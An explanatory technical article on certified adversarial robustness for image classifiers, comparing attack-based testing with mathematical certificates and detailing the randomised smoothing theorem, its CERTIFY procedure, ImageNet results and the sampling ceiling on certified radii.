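# Certified robustness for vision models in use, and the gap between certificates and attack tests

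## What is the difference between certifying a vision model and testing it?

Certifying a vision model means proving that no change to a given image below a stated size can alter the label the model gives it, such as "stop sign", whatever method an attacker uses. Testing, the usual alternative, means attacking the model with the best methods available and counting how often the label stays the same. Both procedures produce a percentage. The certified percentage is best read as a lower bound on the model's robustness to changes of that size, and the tested percentage as an upper bound, rather than as rival measurements of the same thing.

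"Certification" here means a mathematical guarantee, not approval by a regulator or standards body. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry in *Position* that the word alone leads users to expect more security than the proof provides.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to change a model's prediction. In a famous case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon. Newer models also have this weakness. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) still count images as a way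 to attack both plain classifiers and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, put the definition in symbols. For a model $f$ and an original image $x$, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \ne f(x').$$

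Here $d$ is a measure of distance between images, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the evaluator assumes the attacker will make. Without a budget the question would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon.

Most research measures the change in one of two ways. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to all the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1 (a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue). The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of that list, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest single entry:

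$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of what these numbers mean in pixels. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one value by all 255 levels of an ordinary image file, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each, because changing $k$ values by the same amount $c$ gives a length of $c\sqrt{k}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same change spread evenly over all of them is about two thirds of one level per value, less than the smallest change the file can store.

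An ℓ∞ budget instead limits how much each value in the picture can change. A common choice in research is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels at once. Changing every value in that same photograph by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. A robustness figure is therefore nearly meaningless without its norm and budget, and figures in different norms can't be compared directly.

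### What an attack can show

Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. During training, an algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each of the model's weights so that its error falls. The attacker holds the weights still and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel value so that the error rises. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

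$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the image $x$ with label $y$. Every value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever hurts more.

These small changes do so much damage because there are so many of them. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the total mostly cancel out. A model's ability to handle noise is therefore poor evidence that it can withstand an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise of size $\epsilon$, it still mislabelled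 86.2% of adversarial examples.

Stronger attacks take many small steps and clip the result back inside the budget after each one, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes. All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights. Real attackers often know less, but evaluators assume the worst case.

A successful attack proves that a model is not robust on that image, since the evaluator has the altered picture and the wrong label. If the attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable. The gradient guides the search only locally, and on a deep network it can lead to a dead end while a harmful change lies elsewhere within the budget. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a prediction that survives shows only that a specific attack found nothing. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, starts from the observation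 that evaluation often goes wrong and that the errors make models look more robust than they are. Researchers have broken many published defences with better attacks. Wang and colleagues use two of the strongest standard attacks to rank models but do not treat either as ground truth.

### A floor and a ceiling

Testing and certification both bound a model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that it labels correctly and would still label correctly under every change within the budget. Testing with attacks gives an upper bound, empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly after the attacks the evaluator tried. Certification gives a lower bound, certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering the whole budget.

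$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

In a hypothetical test, a classifier mislabels 15 of 100 photographs before any attack. Attacks within the budget change the label on another 15 and leave the remaining 70 correctly labeled. A certification method then proves that no attack within the budget can change the label on 45 of those 70. Empirical robust accuracy is 70%, certified accuracy is 45%, and the true robust accuracy is somewhere between them.

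The evaluator doesn't know whether the remaining 25 images are robust. For each one, either the attacks missed an adversarial example, or none exists and the proof method was too crude to establish that. Better attacks can only lower the 70 and better proofs can only raise the 45. The evaluator can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the true figure is 68%, which would mean the model is good and the proof is weak, or 47%, which would mean the model is much worse than its test score suggests.

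*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a case where weak attacks accounted for part of the gap between tested and proven accuracy. On small networks trained to be provable, correcting three flaws in a standard attack lowered the tested accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. On one of these networks, the corrected accuracy was within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound. This is encouraging, but such networks are the easy case because they are trained to make the proof work.

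### Sound and complete methods

A certification method must be sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is robust. Some methods are also complete, meaning that an adversarial example exists for any image they do not certify. A sound but incomplete method may fail to certify an image that is robust.

A complete method works with the exact set of scores the model could produce on altered images within the budget. An incomplete method encloses that set in a larger, simpler shape that is easier to compute with. If the whole shape lies on the correct label's side of the decision boundary, so does every score inside it, and the certificate is sound. If part of the shape crosses the boundary, the method cannot determine whether that part contains any scores the model could actually produce.

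With a complete method, the lower bound on robust accuracy from certificates can equal the upper bound from attacks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) achieved this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* for a network that reads handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the rest, so the network's robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. Their method treats each unit in the network as either on or off and uses an optimisation solver to search the combinations. This is feasible because many units cannot change state within the budget, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states for them.

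Complete verification does not scale to large networks. It is NP-complete for standard networks, so in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A complete method that runs out of time leaves images undecided, just as an incomplete one does. Approximation is also hard. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the certified radius that a complete method would find. The certified radius is the size of change up to which the certificate for one image holds. Verification of large vision models therefore leaves some images undecided.

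Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic methods, which never certify a fragile image, from probabilistic ones, which may certify one with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. Randomised smoothing, which queries a model on many noisy copies of an image, is probabilistic.

### Robust and certifiable are separate properties

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* against reading a low certified accuracy as a sign of a fragile model, and call robustness and certifiability "logically independent". A model trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in practice, where complete methods can certify high robustness for small models hardened against strong attacks, but most incomplete methods fail on the same kind of model. The certified figure therefore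 depends on the proof method as well as the model.

The opposite case is a linear classifier. A flat boundary separates its two labels, and an image's ℓ2 distance to that boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Certifying the classifier takes one line of arithmetic, but the certificates are tiny if the images lie close to the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The fast gradient sign attack always finds the most damaging change to a linear model's input, so a test and a proof would both give a robust accuracy of 1%. The gap between floor and ceiling is therefore zero, even though the model has little robustness at that budget.

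### A figure for a test set and a certificate for one image

People use certificates in two ways, both described early on in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018). One is to compute certified accuracy once, before deployment, on test images with known labels. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, reported 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. This figure describes the model as a whole and, like any accuracy score, applies to future images only to the extent that they resemble the test images.

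The other way is to compute a certificate for each image as it arrives, and to act only on predictions that have one. A person can handle the rest. This requires abstention, where the system declines to give a prediction or a certificate. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson explain in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) why some abstentions are unavoidable. Any model that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and a tiny change to an image right beside that boundary can change its label. Their networks have an extra output that means "cannot certify this", which the network selects whenever the image is too close to a boundary for the proof to succeed. On a labelled test set, an abstention counts against certified accuracy.

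In use, the system has no label to check against, so it can establish that its prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can earn a certificate, which then guarantees the same wrong prediction for every similar image. Cullen and colleagues complain that many academic papers overlook this because their experiments assume the true class is known.

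Suppose that, in the invented example, 5 of the 15 photographs that the model mislabelled from the start also receive certificates. Certified accuracy stays at 45%, because the evaluator has the labels and excludes those five. Without labels, a deployed system would act on all 50 certified predictions, and 45 would be right. Lecuyer and colleagues call that share, here 90%, the precision on certified examples. The evaluator can estimate it beforehand from labelled images, but nobody can tell from the certificate whether the prediction for a new image is right.

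## How does randomised smoothing produce a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing leaves the neural network as it is and proves something about a second classifier that runs on top of it. The network becomes the base classifier, $f$. To label an image, the system makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each one, runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the label that comes up most often. The smoothed classifier, $g$, is the ideal version of this vote, with no limit on the number of copies:

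$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The formula gives the label $c$ that the base classifier is most likely to output when its input is $x$ plus noise $\eta$. The noise added to each pixel value is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, measured on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and is the same for every image.

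The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certificates cover changes of length 1 or so. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The shifted cloud still overlaps with the old one, which limits how much the vote shares can change.

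Smoothing thus turns a network's tolerance of noise, which does not protect the network itself from attacks, into a guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

### From differential privacy to an exact bound

Cohen and colleagues mention earlier defences that also classified noisy copies of an image, but without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first proof in 2018, and took it from differential privacy. That is a framework for answering questions about a database without revealing whether any one person's record is in it. The algorithm adds enough randomness that altering one record barely shifts the probabilities of its possible answers. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds enough noise that the average score $E_k$ of each label $k$ obeys

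$$E_k(x) \le e^{\beta} E_k(x') + \gamma$$

for any two images $x$ and $x'$ that differ by no more than the attack size. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the guarantee. If $\gamma$ is zero, an attack can at worst divide the leading label's average score by $e^{\beta}$ and multiply a rival's by $e^{\beta}$. The label is therefore safe when its score is more than $e^{2\beta}$ times the runner-up's, which is about 2.7 times at $\beta = 0.5$.

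PixelDP can add the noise to the pixels or further inside the network. Lecuyer and colleagues built the first certified model for ImageNet by adding the noise inside a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and putting the auto-encoder in front of an existing classifier.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger radius for noise added to the pixels. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the noisy copies of the clean image with those of the attacked image. For Gaussian noise, the divergence grows in proportion to $\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2$. Running a classifier on both sets of copies can't increase it, and changing the most common label requires a minimum divergence. A small enough $\delta$ therefore can't change the most common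 label.

The smoothed classifier is more robust than either proof shows. Cohen and colleagues found the exact limit in 2019 with an argument unrelated to differential privacy, so they renamed the method randomized smoothing. Cullen and colleagues judge that it performs best of the three approaches.

### The theorem

Suppose that the base classifier gives noisy copies of $x$ the label $c_A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and gives them any other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta) = c_A$ for every change $\delta$ whose ℓ2 norm is below

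$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies to the left of $z$. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on that curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, 0.99 becomes about 2.33, and 0.01 becomes about −2.33. The bracket is the distance between the top label and the runner-up on this scale, and multiplying it by $\sigma/2$ gives an ℓ2 length in pixel values.

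The certified radius $R$ is large when the noise level is high and one label wins the vote by a wide margin. These conditions are hard to meet together, because more noise makes the base classifier's answers less consistent. As $p_A$ approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. An infinite radius would require $p_A = 1$, which is possible only if the base classifier gives the same label almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other.

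### Why the worst base classifier is linear

With only two labels, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof for this case contains the main idea. For a fixed change $\delta$, the smoothed classifier keeps the label $c_A$ if the base classifier gives $c_A$ to more than half of the shifted cloud around $x + \delta$. The only known fact about the base classifier is that it gives $c_A$ to at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud around $x$. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case, which is the function that satisfies this condition and gives $c_A$ to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

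Finding it amounts to choosing a region of image space in which the label is $c_A$. The region must hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. The best choice is to fill it with the points that are likely under the original cloud and unlikely under the shifted one, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) puts the intuition. More precisely, each point $z$ has a ratio,

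$$\frac{\text{density of the shifted cloud at } z}{\text{density of the original cloud at } z},$$

and the region takes in points in order of increasing ratio until it holds $p_A$ of the original cloud. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud has swapped some low-ratio points for high-ratio ones, and so holds at least as much of the shifted cloud. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933 for a different purpose, to find the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

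For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, the ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, so points with the same ratio form a flat surface perpendicular to $\delta$. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, giving $c_A$ to everything on the near side of one such surface and the other label to everything beyond it.

The rest is arithmetic on a one-dimensional bell curve. The near side has to hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so the surface lies at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the surface by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves the share

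$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

on the near side. This is more than one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since the worst classifier keeps its majority up to that distance, every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does too.

A shorter proof covers any number of labels. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) independently showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's probability under the noise has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. A Lipschitz constant is the most by which a function can multiply a change in its input. A change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ can therefore lower this value for the top label by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raise it for a rival by at most the same amount. The two values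 can't meet until $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ equals the original distance between them. Solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the theorem, including the factor of one half.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call the radius tight because no larger one can be proved from the same information. For any change $\delta$ longer than $R$, they construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ around $x$ but whose smoothed version does not return $c_A$ at $x + \delta$. With two labels, this is the linear classifier from the proof. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the certificate as the tightest possible given only the prediction probability under the noise. To certify a larger radius, an evaluator would have to measure more about the base classifier than these probabilities.

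Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so only the length of the change $\delta$ matters. The changes that the theorem can certify from the two probabilities therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

Although the bound is tight, the nearest adversarial example for a particular network may lie well beyond the certified radius. For a two-class linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged, $R$ equals the exact distance to the boundary. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a kind of classifier for which the certified radius is far too small. Suppose the input is a single number, the noise level is 1, and the base classifier returns B for inputs within 0.67 of zero and A for all others. At zero, the noisy input falls outside the B range about 50.3% of the time, so the smoothed label is A and the certified radius is about 0.007. Moving the input away from zero makes the noisy input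 fall outside that range more often, so the smoothed label is A everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

The theorem has to allow for the worst function because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can have any architecture or size and can even give random answers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bounds depend only on the label's probability and the size of the change, whatever the model or the image. This is a large practical advantage because an evaluator who uses smoothing only has to run the network and count its answers. Methods that follow a change through a network layer by layer require knowledge of the layers and work poorly on large networks.

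The theorem also holds regardless of how the base classifier was trained, but an unsuitable classifier will produce only tiny radii or none. Ordinary training images contain no heavy noise, so an ordinary network is unlikely to label noisy copies consistently. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained PixelDP without noise, certified accuracy fell to nearly zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of noise they later used for certification.

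### The procedures PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to label an image and another, which takes more computation, to certify it.

PREDICT returns only a label. It runs the base classifier on $n$ noisy copies and finds the two most frequent labels, with counts $n_A$ and $n_B$. It then calculates the probability that $n_A + n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. If that probability is no more than a chosen limit $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. For example, if 100 copies receive only two different labels and $\alpha = 0.001$, PREDICT returns the leading label when the split is 67 to 33 but abstains when it is 66 to 34. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$.

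CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. Its inputs are the base classifier, the image, the noise level, two sample sizes and $\alpha$:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number $n_0$ of noisy copies and note the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
2. Draw a much larger number $n$ of fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many of them get that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the label's true probability that is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
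4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.
5. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the label that leads in the small first sample may lead partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its probability. Once the label is chosen, the rest is a standard problem of estimating one fixed probability from independent trials. The first sample can be small because a wrong choice usually just leads to an abstention. If the chosen label is not the most likely one, its true probability is at most one half, so the bound in step 3 will exceed one half in at most a share $\alpha$ of runs. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (the fingerprints that online platforms use to recognise known images), still keeps the two samples separate.

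Step 4 uses the two-label formula even when there are a thousand labels. It cautiously assumes that all votes not cast for the leading label went to a single rival, so $p_B = 1 - \underline{p_A}$. Cohen and colleagues found this close to what typically happens. When the remaining votes are scattered, though, the assumption makes the guarantee weaker than the full theorem allows. For example, if the true probabilities were 45% for the leader and at most 10% for any rival, the full theorem would give a radius of about $0.58\sigma$, but CERTIFY would abstain because the leader has no majority.

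The lower bound in step 3 usually comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For a count of $k$ out of $n$, it is

$$\underline{p_A} = \inf\big\{\,p : \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p) \ge k) > \alpha \,\big\}.$$

The evaluator rules out every probability so low that a count of $k$ or more would occur with a chance of $\alpha$ or less, and keeps the lowest remaining one. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that this is slightly too cautious because counts are whole numbers, so the real failure rate is generally below $\alpha$. His version adds a random draw, which brings the rate to exactly $\alpha$ and gives somewhat larger radii, mostly for images on which nearly all the copies agree.

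### What the failure probability covers

The usual choice is $\alpha = 0.001$, which means that each run of CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. This can happen only through sampling error, when the noise samples happen to favour the leading label and make the lower bound too high. If the lower bound is correct, the guarantee holds with certainty for every change inside the radius, regardless of the attacker's skill.

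The failure probability describes the procedure, not a single result. After CERTIFY returns a radius for an image, the certificate is either true or false, and as Voráček notes, the confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once it has been computed. Someone who certifies 1,000 images should expect at most about one false certificate, but won't know which one it is.

An evaluator also cannot rerun CERTIFY until it produces the desired answer. If 100,000 copies narrowly fail to certify an image, a second attempt at the same $\alpha$ can raise the combined probability of a wrong certificate to almost 0.2%, because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used up the allowed error probability. His alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability $1 - \alpha$. This lets the evaluator check the votes as they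 come in, stop early when the answer is clear, and continue when it isn't.

### A worked example

Let the noise level be 0.5, and suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 fresh noisy copies get the label "stop sign". The observed share is 0.990. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29. The certified radius is

$$R = 0.5 \times 2.29 \approx 1.15.$$

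An attacker with this budget could change 100 pixel values by about 29 of the 255 levels each, and the smoothed label would still be "stop sign".

The formula from the proof also gives the minimum share of noisy copies that still get the label "stop sign" after any change up to that limit. This minimum is 90% for a change of length 0.5 and 61% for a change of length 1.0, and it falls to one half at about 1.15.

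The older proofs certify a much smaller radius from the same votes. With 0.989 for the top label and 0.011 for the runner-up, the PixelDP bound, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, gives a radius of about 0.28, and the bound from Rényi divergence gives about 0.94. All three cases use the same network and noise, so the improvement comes entirely from tighter proofs.

If only 60,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.595, $\Phi^{-1}(0.595)$ is about 0.24, and the radius is about 0.12. The guarantee then covers changes of only about 3 levels to each of the same 100 values. The radius has shrunk to about a tenth of its earlier size, although the leading label's share of the vote has fallen by less than half. With 50,300 votes, the label would still have a majority in the sample, but the lower bound would be about 0.498, which is below one half, so CERTIFY would abstain.

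Lowering the failure probability $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius by only about 0.01 in the first case. Large radii are harder to certify, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this doesn't prove that the true probability is 1.

### What exactly is guaranteed

The certificate for the stop sign means that the smoothed classifier gives the label "stop sign" to every image within an ℓ2 distance of 1.15 from this one. The probability that the random noise in CERTIFY leads to a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

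This guarantee does not cover the base classifier, which may well have an adversarial example within that distance and may disagree with the smoothed classifier on the original image. In the strip example, the base classifier returns B at zero and the smoothed classifier returns A. If a company certified the smoothed classifier but then ran the base classifier once per image to save time, it would have no certificate for the system it was using.

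A running system can't evaluate the smoothed classifier exactly either, so it relies on a procedure such as PREDICT. If the certificate is true, PREDICT will return a wrong label for an attacked image inside the radius with probability at most $\alpha$, but it may abstain. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this with a change just short of the certified radius, where the vote may be almost evenly split. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear margin. In the worked example, requiring at least 60% of the vote to stay with "stop sign" would cut the radius from about 1.15 to about 1.02.

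As with any certificate, the label may still be wrong. If the photograph shows a yield sign but the classifier labels 99,000 noisy copies "stop sign", CERTIFY returns the same radius of 1.15.

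## How large a perturbation can smoothing certify, and what limits it?

Smoothing can certify about 70% of ImageNet photographs against changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, but fewer than a third against changes of length 3.0. Even a change of length 3.0 is small. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by about 2 of the 255 levels. The number of noisy copies, the accuracy lost to noise and the number of pixels all limit the certified radius.

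### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues (2019) set the baseline by certifying 49% of their test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% at 0.5 by denoising each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, which helped most at large radii.

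| | Images tested | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

No single system achieves all the results in a row, because each team picked the best noise level for each radius. The 49% from 2019 comes from a classifier with σ = 0.25, which labels 67% of unaltered images correctly but certifies none at a radius of 1.0. The 12% at 3.0 comes from one with σ = 1.0, which labels only 44% of unaltered images correctly. Anyone deploying such a system must choose the noise level before knowing how strong the attack will be.

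The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the true value at a radius of 0.5 could plausibly be from about 65% to 82%, and the lead over Carlini and colleagues at that radius may be due to chance. The lead at 3.0 is too large to be due to chance. On their own test images, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 13% for the older method with off-the-shelf parts and 22% for a fine-tuned version.

Some newer figures are much larger. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) Besides counting votes, the method calculates how noise would spread through a locally linear approximation of the network. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on the top label's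 probability, and a linear approximation can overstate that probability. The figures are therefore certificates only if the method also bounds its approximation error.

### Preparing the base classifier for noise

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers, without changes to the theorem or the CERTIFY procedure. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images, a practice called noise augmentation. Their rough justification is that reducing the usual training error on such images raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly. Certified accuracy fell when they trained at a different noise level from the one used for certification, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

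Salman and colleagues added attacks to the training. For each training image, they search for a small change that lowers the smoothed classifier's average score for the right label. They then add noise to the altered image and train the network on the result. With $F_y$ for the score that the network gives the right label, the search maximises

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x' + \eta)\big].$$

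The order of the logarithm and the average matters a lot. Cohen and colleagues tried attacking the average of $-\log F_y(x'+\eta)$, which means looking for an adversarial example of the base classifier that still works under noise, and found it ineffective. The version above attacks the average score directly. Salman and colleagues estimate that average from one to eight noisy copies during training. Their method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, gave noticeably worse certificates. Neither kind of training guarantees robustness by itself, but the theorem holds for any base classifier.

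Denoised smoothing avoids training a special classifier by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary one and treating the pair as the base classifier. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, an early version with a purpose-built denoiser certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. They replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures, which is almost exactly the task smoothing requires.

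A diffusion model works with a schedule of steps, and at step $t$ the picture is a mixture of image and noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Diffusion step $t$ has the same proportion of noise as smoothing at level $\sigma$ when $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. The system finds that step, then multiplies each noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passes the estimate to the classifier. Generating a picture from scratch normally takes hundreds of passes, but here a single pass gave better accuracy than multiple passes. Carlini and colleagues suspect that further passes can only destroy information about the original image, since each one adds a little new noise and the model fills in details.

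The jump to 71.1% doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison. The system used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, both pretrained by others, and it benefited from extra training data that most competing systems lacked. The classifier gets 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images right.

The advantage also disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, the diffusion method certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained model in the same comparison reached 23.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the weakness to the denoiser. Its output equals the clean image plus an error from misjudging the noise, and that error grows with σ. They search, usually with one gradient step, for noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading, then fine-tune the classifier on those images.

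### The ceiling set by the number of samples

CERTIFY cannot return a radius above a fixed multiple of the noise level, however good the network is. Suppose that all $n$ noisy copies get the same label. If the label's true probability were $p_A$, a unanimous vote would happen with probability $p_A^n$, so the evaluator can rule out only the values for which $p_A^n$ is at most $\alpha$. The lower bound on $p_A$ is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and

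$$R \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$ the ceiling works out as follows:

| Noisy copies ($n$) | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

This ceiling applies even to a network that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. It also explains why certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. The main results table of Cohen and colleagues lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which must be an error because the ceiling at that σ is 1.91. Their appendix gives σ = 1.0.

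Extra copies help less and less. Using a million would take ten times the computation and raise the largest certifiable radius by 14%, from 3.81σ to about 4.35σ.

Certifying a radius just below the ceiling requires nearly all of an image's noisy copies to get the same label. For a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 copies, no more than 3 may get a different label. With 100,000 copies, about 100 may, which is roughly three times the proportion. The two diffusion-based results in the ImageNet table used 10,000 copies, so more sampling would probably raise their figures at 3.0 somewhat.

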